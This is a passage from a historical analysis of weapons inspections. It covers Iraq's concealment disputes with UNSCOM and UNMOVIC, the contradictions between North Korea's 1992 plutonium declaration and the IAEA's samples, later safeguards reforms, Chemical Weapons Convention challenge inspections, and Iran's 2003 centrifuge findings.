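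Escorts from Iraq's Special Security Organization (SSO) accompanied inspectors to sensitive sites, supposedly to get them in quickly. A former SSO officer later told the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, that escorts who learned the destination would warn the site in code by walkie-talkie. The officer in charge could then use any means to keep the inspectors out until his men had cleared the site, which gave Iraq some control over the timing of visits it had agreed to.

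UNSCOM had good evidence that Iraq had concealed things in the past. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, quotes an October 1996 UN report that described "an organized mechanism of concealment". By then, Iraq had acknowledged that officials approved false statements to the inspectors. In October 1996 it also admitted hiding missile parts and production tools in July 1991, and said it had destroyed them in March 1992.

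The evidence that Iraq was still concealing something was weaker. Inspectors regularly found files missing, rooms freshly cleaned and computers blank, and they saw convoys leave as they approached. UNSCOM also counted refusals as evidence, because it expected Iraq to block an inspection rather than let inspectors find anything. The refusals certainly breached Iraq's obligations, but inspectors could not tell from a refusal or a departing convoy what Iraq was protecting. UNSCOM itself conceded that some friction was understandable at sites like these.

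According to a Washington Institute account of a 1998 talk, Scott Ritter, who had just resigned from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), said it had detailed information that Iraq was hiding three nuclear weapons, complete except for their cores. The information included the names of the Special Security Organization officers and the type of trucks involved. Ritter added that Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days, so any delay could make an inspection futile. An inspector who believed this could find nothing and conclude that the weapons had just been moved. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had stocks of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons in 2003.

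### Presidential sites and the end of UNSCOM's work

In the autumn of 1997, the dispute extended to the presidential palaces. Iraq refused UNSCOM entry to an SSO site in a presidential area, banned American inspectors and threatened to shoot down the U-2s, then backed down in November under UN pressure. In January 1998 it stopped another inspection of the concealment system after one day. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad in February and negotiated a memorandum that restricted how inspectors could visit presidential sites. The Security Council endorsed the memorandum and decided to review sanctions every sixty days, which gave Iraq some hope that the sanctions would be lifted.

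Two discoveries that summer ended the calm. In June news leaked that laboratories had found traces of the nerve agent VX on warhead fragments. On 18 July inspectors at Iraqi Air Force headquarters found a document listing the chemical munitions that Iraq had used in its war with Iran. Iraqi officials agreed to let them copy it, then offered only notes or a redacted version, and finally took it from the chief inspector. According to the Iraqi official in charge of dealing with the inspectors, a brigadier went to prison for failing to hide the document while they waited outside. Saddam then ordered a committee to clear such records out of the weapons factories.

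In early August Aziz demanded that UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, tell the Council that Iraq had disarmed. Butler refused. Iraq suspended cooperation on 5 August and stopped all monitoring on 31 October, then reversed both decisions two weeks later under threat of air strikes. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq's conduct had prevented any progress. The inspectors left that day, and within hours the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign. Iraq announced that it would never let UNSCOM return.

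By late 1998, Iraqi leaders had strong reasons to doubt that cooperation would end sanctions. In March 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998, Congress passed a law making the overthrow of Saddam's government official US policy. Saddam told his advisers several times that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

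In the signalling model, even an actor with nothing to hide refuses inspection if the direct harm from it, c, is greater than the benefit, B, plus the penalty for refusing, R. In 1998, Iraq's leaders thought B was close to zero. They also thought inspections of the security services endangered Saddam's life, which made c very high. R turned out to be four days of bombing, which Saddam later regarded as the worst he could expect from Western military pressure. When R became the threat of invasion in 2002, Iraq let inspectors back in.

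### The inspectors' return, 2002–2003

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Iraq refused to admit it for almost three years. In November 2002 Resolution 1441 found Iraq in breach of its obligations, demanded a new declaration and gave inspectors immediate access to every site, including the palaces. Between 27 November and 18 March 2003 UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had not been inspected before.

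Cooperation was uneven but better than in 1998. Saddam told senior officials in December to cooperate completely, and said the Republican Guard should show inspectors even its battle plans if asked. The government dropped its initial opposition to U-2 flights and to private interviews with scientists. On 1 March it began destroying its Al Samud II missiles, which it had put into serial production in 2002. The missiles had flown 183 kilometres in tests, beyond the 150-kilometre limit, so Iraq had kept breaking at least the missile rules.

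Fear of giving the United States a pretext for war also made officials less open. In the talk *Cheaters Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) described an instruction that staff should never mention nerve gas. Iraq had none, but officials did not want eavesdroppers to hear the words. They also removed some historical information from the new declaration because it concerned equipment or research with both civilian and military uses, although inspectors already had it. Foreign governments were likely to interpret these precautions as concealment.

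### What the search found after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that Iraq held stocks of banned weapons in 2003. It said some might have existed, but not enough to matter militarily. Between 2004 and 2011, American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions, all dating from the 1980s.

The evidence that Iraq had no usable stocks included officers' accounts as well as the failure to find any. Iraqi officers told the investigators that Saddam would have used chemical weapons to save his government if he had had any. An officer who knew how Iraq had prepared chemical attacks in the 1980s looked for the same preparations in one Republican Guard corps in 2003 and saw no special ammunition convoys, decontamination units or orders to put on protective gear.

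The Iraq Survey Group also said it had clear evidence that Saddam intended to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. Writing in detention, his secretary said Saddam told scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds". Aziz believed Saddam would have restarted the nuclear programme first, but said Saddam never formally stated this. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist from the old bomb programme, also expected a restart but had never heard Saddam say so explicitly. The industry minister, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, said Saddam told officials that Iraq did not intend to return to its old programmes if the Security Council kept its commitment to rid the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

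These witnesses were mostly prisoners reconstructing Saddam's plans, so the finding about his intentions is less certain than the one about stocks. If the finding about intentions is right, he had a hidden aim that inspectors could barely have detected. He had told his scientists to keep their knowledge in their heads.

### Explanations for the obstruction

The best-known explanation, deterrence by doubt, is that Saddam gave up the weapons to escape sanctions but wanted Iran, and perhaps Israel and rebels at home, to suspect that he still had some. Braut-Hegghammer notes that UN inspectors suggested something similar to Washington and London as early as 1992, and that postwar investigators reached the same conclusion. This motive would explain why Iraq destroyed its weapons but didn't try hard enough to prove it.

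Saddam misled his own generals about his weapons and worried about Iran, but neither fact shows that he obstructed inspectors in order to frighten Iran. According to Huwaysh, until December 2002 Saddam told the generals to leave the rest to him because he had "something in his hand". Aziz said that morale fell rapidly when Saddam then told senior officers they would have to fight without chemical or biological weapons. In March 2003 Saddam again implied that he had a secret weapon. His secretary said that Saddam worried about Israel's arsenal and Iran's nuclear ambitions.

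The captured records offer little support for the theory. *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new evidence for it. Braut-Hegghammer studied correspondence from early 2002, when the government considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Officials objected that publication would violate non-proliferation treaties, expose former suppliers and reveal details of Iraq's missiles. She does not report anyone arguing that Iraq needed to keep Iran guessing, although this was an obvious time to raise that argument. But Saddam discussed sensitive matters with as few people as possible, so the lack of any mention in the files does not rule out the motive.

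A second possibility is that Iraq was shielding the security services that protected Saddam. This explanation fits the disputes of the late 1990s especially well, because UNSCOM sought access to the organisations that knew where he slept and how his guards worked. A former official said Saddam was convinced that inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers. The same official said that in late 1998 Saddam ordered guards to keep inspectors out of a Ba'ath Party building for this reason. On another occasion he left a presidential site through the back gate as inspectors arrived. He had some grounds for suspicion, because American officials acknowledged in January 1999 that they had collected intelligence in Iraq through UNSCOM.

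The material officials hid before inspections also supports this view. The SSO told its staff to hide papers about Saddam's family, prisoners and human rights abuses, and photographs of senior officials. Huwaysh ordered factory directors to conceal evidence of illegal purchases of conventional arms from Russia, Belarus and the former Yugoslavia. An inspector who saw men carrying boxes out of a back door could not tell whether the boxes held these secrets or hidden weapons.

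Iraq was also evasive about the history of its weapons, including at sites that had little to do with Saddam's safety, which the need to protect him does not explain. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders had trapped themselves. Each new admission exposed earlier lies and made sanctions less likely to be lifted, but continued denial also kept sanctions in place.

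Iraq's leaders faced this dilemma in early 1995, when they argued over whether to admit to having had a biological weapons program. In a recorded meeting that May, Aziz told Saddam that an admission would help Russia and France argue Iraq's case in the Security Council. Kamel feared that it would reopen every other file, because Iraq had built its earlier declarations around the omission. As a compromise, Iraq made the implausible claim on 1 July that it had produced the agents but never put them into weapons. When Kamel's defection forced fuller admissions in August, they increased suspicion, as he had predicted. According to the CIA, they made Western governments see Iraq as an even more capable deceiver.

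Iraqi officials' fear of incriminating their government explains the fight over the Air Force document better than concern for Saddam's safety does. Officials told the Iraq Survey Group they worried that Iran would use proof of chemical attacks to sue for reparations.

Braut-Hegghammer also found that subordinates often disobeyed orders to cooperate. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the person who carries out an order has different interests from the person who gives it. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to help the inspectors. Some employees buried centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the government to fall. The weapons industry even hid some of its purchases from the agency that enforced UN rules inside Iraq.

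Iraq's leaders were not sure what their own people were doing. Huwaysh recalled that in 2001 Saddam asked him whether he was running any programmes that Saddam did not know about. Huwaysh suspected a test and said no. Braut-Hegghammer reads such questions as signs that leaders could not fully oversee their scientists, though a ruler interested in restarting the work might have asked the same thing. When Saddam told ministers in late 2002 that Iraq had nothing, Huwaysh in turn wondered whether he was hiding something, because the United States seemed so certain.

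*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts the cheater's dilemma but argues that Braut-Hegghammer puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. It argues that the main obstacle was the United States' failure to convince Iraq that compliance would be rewarded. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Iraq was in fact still hiding a great deal, but the suspicion that compliance would go unrewarded grew stronger over the decade. Ekéus later agreed that American politics had made lifting sanctions untenable.

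The explanations conflict most clearly over whether Saddam wanted the doubt about his weapons to persist. The doubt was useful to him if he was deterring Iran, whereas under the cheater's dilemma he wanted to end it but no admission he could find would do so. The records better support the cheater's dilemma, especially for 2002 and 2003, when he ordered officials to cooperate in the hope that a clean report would end sanctions. Protecting the security services fits either explanation and probably accounts for many of the confrontations at the palaces. The recordings are good evidence of what Saddam told his advisers, but they cannot establish what he kept from them.

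Obstruction was weak evidence that Iraq still had weapons, because so many motives could produce it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider in 1998 thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq still had weapons. If an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time and a disarmed Iraq 75% of the time, seeing obstruction should raise that estimate only to about 55%. The estimate would rise much further if a disarmed Iraq had been unlikely to obstruct, as many governments seem to have assumed.

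### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

Access alone could not have cleared Iraq, because the remaining dispute was largely about whether all its weapons could be accounted for. Inspectors needed a reliable count of the weapons destroyed, but Iraq had destroyed weapons secretly in 1991, so the count depended on fragments in the desert and the word of Iraqi officials.

Inspectors had little reason to trust Iraq's word. UNSCOM reported that Iraq had scattered unrelated parts at the places where it destroyed warheads, to make the wreckage appear to match its claims. For six years Iraq said it had blown up its missile launchers in July 1991. When UNSCOM found no sign of this in aerial images, Iraq changed the date to October. The launchers may well have been gone by then, but inspectors now had difficulty telling Iraq's true claims from its false ones.

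The Air Force document implied that Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If so, about 6,000 more should have remained in 1991, though nobody had seen any of them. Ritter said Iraq might still have several thousand bombs and 700 tons of chemical agent. The discrepancy could equally have come from bad wartime records or an inflated estimate in Iraq's declaration. Production and destruction records might have settled the question, but Iraq said it had kept no records of the destruction, and after July 1998 it was purging old papers from its factories.

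Wreckage made another type of bomb, the R-400, hard to account for. Iraq had made 1,550 and said it had secretly destroyed more than 1,000, including the biological bombs it had admitted to in 1995. About 500 were too badly damaged to count. UNSCOM asked for records of the bombs' parachute tail sections, because the number of tails would limit how many bombs Iraq could have built. Even with a perfect count, inspectors would not have known how many bombs had held biological agents, and Iraq admitted that its own figures for particular agents were guesses.

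Iraq also said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard, a blistering agent, shortly after the Gulf War. It argued that the contents would have decayed long ago, so the shells no longer mattered. But in 1997 and 1998 inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site, and tests showed the agent was still 94 to 97% pure. UNSCOM therefore insisted that Iraq account for the 550, which would have been very hard to do if its army really had lost them amid a defeat.

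Iraq and UNSCOM disagreed about whether the destroyed weapons had contained VX. Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of the nerve agent but had never put it into weapons. It had documents for production in 1988 but no verifiable evidence for 1990. In April 1997 UNSCOM took samples from the remains of missile warheads that Iraq had blown up in secret. Laboratories found breakdown products of nerve agents, particularly VX, and a VX stabiliser. American tests confirmed the result in February 1998, while later French and Swiss analyses were inconclusive on VX. In October 1998 international experts nevertheless concluded that the VX traces contradicted Iraq's claim that the warheads had never held chemical agents.

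Iraq denied the finding and accused the Americans of tampering with the samples. "We lost faith with UNSCOM after VX," the Iraqi science adviser Amir al-Sa'adi said later. The traces were evidence that Iraq had lied about the past, but not that it still had filled warheads. If inspectors had supervised the destruction, they could have sampled and counted the warheads while they were intact. By 1998 they could confirm neither their contents nor their exact number.

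Iraq's history of lying also reduced the value of inspections that found nothing. A clean report removes little suspicion when outsiders doubt that inspectors can find hidden weapons, and the revelations of 1995 had convinced many that Iraq could fool inspectors. The inspectors of 2003 may have been much harder to fool, but Iraq's past success made that difficult to believe.

In early 2003 al-Sa'adi and his colleagues proposed ways to settle the remaining questions about what Iraq had destroyed. Braut-Hegghammer reports that Blix thought the proposals could have worked within months, perhaps weeks. She believes they could have answered the questions in substance, though never completely. The UN withdrew its staff on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

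## North Korea's plutonium declaration and the stricter rules of the 1990s

In May 1992, ten months after Iraq admitted enriching uranium in secret, North Korea gave the IAEA its first full account of its nuclear material. By July the agency had physical evidence that the account was wrong. The evidence came from nuclear waste and smears of dust that North Korea had let inspectors take away.

### A late declaration

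North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) mentions wide reports that the Soviet Union had required this before it would supply power reactors, which never arrived. New members have 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. North Korea took more than six years and tried to attach political conditions.

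In 1986, with no inspectors present, North Korea started a reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. The reactor has a graphite core and burns natural uranium, much like the reactors Britain used in the 1950s to make plutonium for its first warheads. Plutonium is the main alternative to enriched uranium as a bomb material.

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, and the country submitted its declaration, known as the initial report, on 4 May. Until then the IAEA had officially known only of a Soviet-supplied research reactor and one small related facility. The report listed the Yongbyon reactor, two much larger reactors under construction, a fuel factory and a "Radiochemical Laboratory". *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes the laboratory as a plant for extracting plutonium, 180 metres long and six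 storeys high.

Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, toured the unfinished plant that month. North Korean officials told him that the plant had separated about 100 grams of plutonium in the spring of 1990, in a single operation, from a few damaged fuel rods. A bomb needs several kilograms. The North Koreans also invited IAEA officials to visit any site in the country, whether or not the initial report listed it.

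North Korea's declaration was much more open than Iraq's claim in April 1991 that it had nothing nuclear to declare. North Korea may have given up little by making it, because newspapers had reported in 1989 that Yongbyon had a suspected plutonium plant. Denying that the building existed would have been hard, so the remaining secret was how often North Korea had used it.

### How the samples contradicted the declaration

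In a reactor, some atoms of uranium-238 absorb a neutron and turn into plutonium-239. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of that plutonium absorbs further neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and then plutonium-241. The share of plutonium-240 therefore rises with irradiation, and a laboratory can use it to estimate how long and at what power the reactor ran with that fuel inside.

To extract the plutonium, workers dissolve the fuel and separate its elements chemically. This process is called reprocessing, and one run is called a campaign. A little plutonium always ends up in the waste. Chemical separation affects all plutonium isotopes equally, so the plutonium in the waste and the product from one batch of fuel should have the same mix of isotopes.

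Inspectors can also estimate when plutonium was last reprocessed by measuring the americium in it. Half of the plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 in about 14 years, and reprocessing removes the americium. One year after reprocessing, there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241. After two years there are about 10, and after three years about 16.

Inspectors wiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Albright recounts that the americium in these smears pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had declared only the one in 1990.

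The plutonium and the waste did not match either. According to *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*, the plutonium that North Korea showed to inspectors was 2.4% plutonium-240, while the plutonium traces in the waste were about 2.25%. A single batch of fuel should have given the same percentage in both, so there had to be other waste that matched the declared plutonium and other plutonium that matched the declared waste. In a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match".

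The third discrepancy concerned the fuel itself. The IAEA calculated that it had undergone more irradiation than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium.

The agency could not tell from this evidence how much plutonium was missing, because a gram and a kilogram from the same fuel have identical isotope ratios. Albright's figures give a wide range. Fuel with the measured isotopes would have contained a little under 0.3 kilograms of plutonium per tonne. The damaged rods that North Korea declared, about 70 by his estimate, would have held some 130 grams, part of which went into the waste. Half of the reactor's 50-tonne core would have held about 7 kilograms, and the whole core about 14. American officials said the reactor had stood idle for around 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload at least half of the core.

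The inspectors considered an innocent-looking explanation, that North Korea had reprocessed extra fuel from the Soviet research reactor and obtained at most a few tens of grams. North Korea itself said that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought such arguments might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box measurements. *Nuclear archaeology* says the IAEA concluded that the undeclared plutonium amounted to kilograms, but Blix told the Council that the analysis could not distinguish grams from kilograms. Blix's account is safer to follow.

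### Two hidden waste sites

The volume of waste could settle how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 100 grams would leave about 20 cubic metres and 7 kilograms about 1,400.

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit two sites at Yongbyon where the agency suspected waste was stored. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory, in which the officials saw a single storey containing military equipment. They had brought no instruments that could detect a hidden basement.

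Satellite pictures from the United States then showed the inspectors what they had missed. Pictures taken during the same building's construction showed two storeys and trenches, apparently for pipes, running towards the laboratory. North Korea had since banked earth around the lower storey. Other pictures showed an outdoor site laid out like a waste store, very similar to one the IAEA knew at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Workers had covered the North Korean site with soil, erased the road to it and planted trees. An American official told Albright that the camouflage dated from shortly before the inspections began.

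The IAEA asked to return to the building, visit the outdoor site and take samples at both. North Korea withdrew its open invitation and refused. It argued that the sites were military and non-nuclear and that the agency had relied on information from a third party, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). North Korean officials also feared setting a precedent for inspections of military sites.

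On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The safeguards agreement lets the IAEA seek this additional access when its information, including the state's own explanations, is not adequate for its work. The agency had never used the procedure against an undeclared site. Blix showed the satellite pictures to the agency's governing board in a closed session, and on 25 February the board declared the access "essential and urgent".

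North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during Team Spirit, a large American and South Korean military exercise that had just resumed. Two days later it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

North Korea's conduct is easier to explain if it thought the first inspections carried little risk of discovery and the special inspection carried a high one. A government with real military secrets might also have refused the special inspection, and North Korea had reason to distrust intelligence from the United States. But the IAEA offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided it could take its samples. The refusal also covered exactly the places where evidence about the plutonium was likely to be, unlike many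 of the confrontations over Saddam Hussein's palaces.

### The fuel rods and the Agreed Framework

In June 1993, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT a day before it would have taken effect. It claimed that this gave it a unique status, under which it owed the IAEA only "continuity of safeguards". In practice, it allowed only very limited inspections. Before one visit in August, it said inspectors could change only the tapes and batteries in their surveillance equipment, as Blix recorded in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). By December, the IAEA reported that safeguards no longer gave any meaningful assurance even about the declared sites.

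Inspectors could still determine from the fuel rods how long they had been in the reactor. North Korea maintained that nearly all the fuel was the original load from 1986. If so, rods from known positions should show eight years of irradiation, rather than the roughly five expected if North Korea had replaced the core in 1989. The IAEA asked to set aside a few hundred of the roughly 8,000 rods as they came out and record each one's position in the reactor.

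North Korea began unloading in May 1994 without these measures. It offered to let inspectors sample rods later from the storage pond, but by then nobody could tell which part of the core a rod had come from. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) reports that the agency proposed three workable alternatives and found no technical or safety reason to reject any of them. North Korea had said the unloading would take two months, but according to Albright, a second unloading machine, unknown to Western intelligence, helped finish it in under one. By early June, inspectors had lost the chance to sample rods whose positions in the core were known. Like Iraq's unrecorded destruction of missiles in 1991, the unloading removed evidence that could have cleared or incriminated North Korea.

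The United States began seeking sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and his talks with Kim Il Sung led to the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium plants. In return it would receive heavy oil and two modern power reactors. South Korea would pay most of the reactors' estimated $4 billion cost. The IAEA would monitor the freeze but would have to wait at least five years to see the waste sites.

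Fischer interprets this as an American decision to accept uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had already made in order to stop it from making more. The bargain froze known production for eight years, but Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, points out that inspectors had no authority to search beyond Yongbyon and one unfinished reactor elsewhere. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and declared its withdrawal from the NPT the next month. It carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

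It is still unknown whether North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb in 1992. In 2008, during later disarmament talks, North Korea declared that it had produced 37 kilograms in all and handed over thousands of pages of reactor records. It continued to deny any significant reprocessing before 2003. Albright, who had set out the case for suspicion in 1994, told reporters the records were consistent with North Korea's account and would have been extremely hard to forge. Lewis quotes him in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns* and adds that the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed in 1993 with the estimate that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

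The disputed amount of plutonium is now small compared with what North Korea produced later. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) estimates that the stock in 2020 was about 40 kilograms if North Korea kept the first core in place until 1994, and about 46 if it replaced the core in 1989. The uncertainty in each estimate is larger than the difference between them.

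Inspectors might still be able to find out which history is true. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, simulated waste from both histories and tested whether a statistical model could tell them apart. The model favoured the correct history each time. However, the simulation put all the waste in a single tank and ignored the possibility that North Korea had unloaded part of the core. A test on real waste would require access that North Korea has refused since 1992.

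### Why North Korea let the samples leave

The simplest explanation is that North Korea did not know what the laboratories could do. The IAEA had acquired much more sensitive techniques only months before, during its work in Iraq. Former participants interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, by the American national laboratory PNNL, recall that North Korea accepted the smears voluntarily and "didn't know how powerful it was". Events at the plant support their account. When inspectors asked for highly radioactive waste, technicians had to improvise a way to reach it, and some reportedly received excessive doses of radiation. A government that had planned to deceive the laboratories would probably have prepared those samples more carefully.

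But someone in North Korea clearly understood that waste was dangerous evidence, or nobody would have buried a waste site and planted trees on it. Both can be true, because the camouflage would deceive a visitor or a camera and kept the largest body of evidence out of reach, but it did not remove invisible traces in a glove box. The interviews are recollections of people on the IAEA's side, though, and no North Korean document has confirmed what officials in Pyongyang expected.

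North Korea had apparently joined the NPT to obtain Soviet reactors. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and North Korea had more reason to seek trade, recognition and security assurances from the United States, all of which required better relations. These aims explain why it accepted inspections at all, but not why it let inspectors remove samples that contradicted its declaration. It must have misjudged the risk of exposure or thought exposure would do it little harm.

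Some critics of the Agreed Framework saw the affair as successful extortion, because North Korea was promised two reactors for stopping something it should never have started. North Korea certainly used inspectors' access as a bargaining tool from 1993. In March 1994 it blocked some measurements at the Radiochemical Laboratory, then permitted them as "a special exception" because of developments in its talks with Washington. That September it made an inspection of a new production line depend on the next round of talks.

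It is much harder to show that North Korea planned this in 1992, because it would have had to foresee that the samples would expose it, that the Security Council would hesitate over sanctions, and that Washington would offer concessions. More likely, it miscalculated in 1992 and discovered during the next year that it could gain something from other countries' suspicion. Unlike Iraq, North Korea turned part of R, the penalty for refusing, into a reward.

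### What the IAEA changed

After Iraq, the IAEA needed better ways to find undeclared nuclear work. North Korea showed that inspectors could catch a false declaration and still be unable to reach the evidence they needed. The agency's reforms did more to help inspectors find undeclared work than to help them gain access when a state refused it.

One change was the use of outside intelligence. The board accepted satellite pictures as grounds for demanding access, which set a precedent for using other information that governments had collected themselves. But governments choose what to share, and they may be mistaken or have their own motives. North Korea accused IAEA officials of joining a hostile power's plot. The agency's best answer was that its doubts came from its own samples, and that it had used the pictures only to decide where to look next.

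In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloths, and laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. Particles stick in cracks, ventilation ducts and drains, where they can survive a thorough cleaning. In Iraq, according to the IAEA, analysts found uranium with so little uranium-235 that it could only have come from electromagnetic separation, the method used by Iraq's calutrons. In 1995 the IAEA's board approved sampling as a regular tool at places inspectors already had the right to visit. A positive result can prove that a material was present, but a negative one is weaker evidence, because inspectors may have swabbed the wrong building.

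Going further required new legal authority. In May 1997 the board approved the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state may add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so must declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, every building on a nuclear site, and its manufacture and export of specified equipment, as well as its nuclear material. Under the protocol, Iraq would have had to list the buildings at Tuwaitha where it worked on the bomb and declare that it was assembling calutrons. It could still have lied, but it would have had to tell many more lies, and inspectors could have checked each one against export records, satellite pictures or dust samples.

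The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", normally on 24 hours' notice. The notice can be as short as two hours for another building at a site they are already visiting. They may take environmental samples. The state may ask for managed access, which protects commercial secrets or other sensitive information while still letting inspectors answer their question. They might, for example, swab a machine without photographing it.

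These rights have limits. The agency may not check the whole declaration mechanically or systematically. It can ask to take samples at a place the state never declared, but if the state cannot provide access, it need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency nearby or by other means. The protocol is also voluntary. Most NPT members have brought one into force, but North Korea never did.

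Even so, the protocol affects what the IAEA will conclude. As *Nuclear archaeology* explains, the agency reserves its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material is in peaceful use for states that have one. For other states with full safeguards, its conclusion covers only the material they have declared. Readers can therefore tell from the wording whether the inspectors had a serious chance of finding something undeclared.

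The events of these years did less to strengthen special inspections. The board confirmed that the IAEA could demand access to an undeclared site, but North Korea showed that a determined government could still refuse. Fischer calls the procedure "very confrontational", and the IAEA is not publicly known to have demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since.

### Challenge inspections

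Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997, tried to remove the option of refusing inspection. Any member state may request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, public or private, and the inspected state has no right to turn the inspectors away. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the treaty created, carries out the inspections. Its executive council can stop a request it finds frivolous or abusive, but only with a three-quarters majority and within 12 hours.

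The host does have some control over timing and over what the inspectors see. It learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It then has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site, and the two sides may spend another 72 hours negotiating the exact boundary and the terms of entry. Inspectors may wait 108 hours after landing, or five days from the first notice, before they get inside. To discourage the host from removing anything in the meantime, the rules require it to start recording the vehicles that leave within 12 hours of the team's arrival, and inspectors can later check traffic at the exits.

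Managed access applies inside the boundary. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances. It may also let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of opening all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer another way of settling the concern.

Ideally, managed access lowers c, the direct cost of inspection, and leaves p, the chance of detection, almost unchanged. Random selection can help achieve this. Suppose one of a site's 20 rooms contains a banned chemical, and inspectors may enter 10. They have a 50% chance of entering the right room if they choose at random, but the chance may be zero if the host chooses. A five-day delay reduces p for anything that can be driven away, but probably reduces it less for chemical residue in concrete and pipework.

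No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in the nearly three decades since the treaty came into force. Governments have reason to hesitate, because a request is a public accusation, may reveal how the accuser got its information, and may lead the accused to retaliate with a request of its own. If the inspectors arrived too late and found nothing, the suspect would look innocent. The right may still deter some cheating, but only if states believe that somebody would use it, which becomes harder to believe the longer nobody does.

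### Sampling in Iran, 2003

Iran was an early test of the IAEA's newer methods. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site near Natanz. When IAEA officials visited in February 2003, they found Iran building a plant to enrich uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. Iran said it had developed the technology by itself, from published information and computer simulations, and had never tested a centrifuge with nuclear material.

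Inspectors soon found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared, in samples from Natanz. The IAEA also wanted to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran admitted making centrifuge parts. Iran limited access in March and refused sampling until August. Inspectors noticed that workers had altered the building considerably by then. Their samples still contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium.

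In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye between 1998 and 2002. It attributed the highly enriched particles to contamination on parts bought abroad. This explanation contradicted its earlier claim to have worked alone. In 2005 the IAEA compared the particles with centrifuge components from Pakistan, and the results tended to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium, consistent with Iran's new explanation.

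The particles were thus strong evidence that Iran's declaration was false, but much weaker evidence of what Iran had made. Anyone who inferred from them that Iran was producing bomb-grade uranium would probably have been wrong. The case also provides little evidence about the Additional Protocol, because Iran signed it only in December 2003. The inspectors depended on an exile group's information and on Iran's permission to take samples. Iran had far more warning than North Korea of what a swab could detect, and several months to renovate, but it still could not remove the traces.

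## Syria's incomplete chemical weapons declaration, 2013–2026

Iran changed its account within months after inspectors took samples at its workshop. The OPCW had similar evidence in Syria for ten years, but the weapons stayed hidden until the government fell.

### The bargain of September 2013

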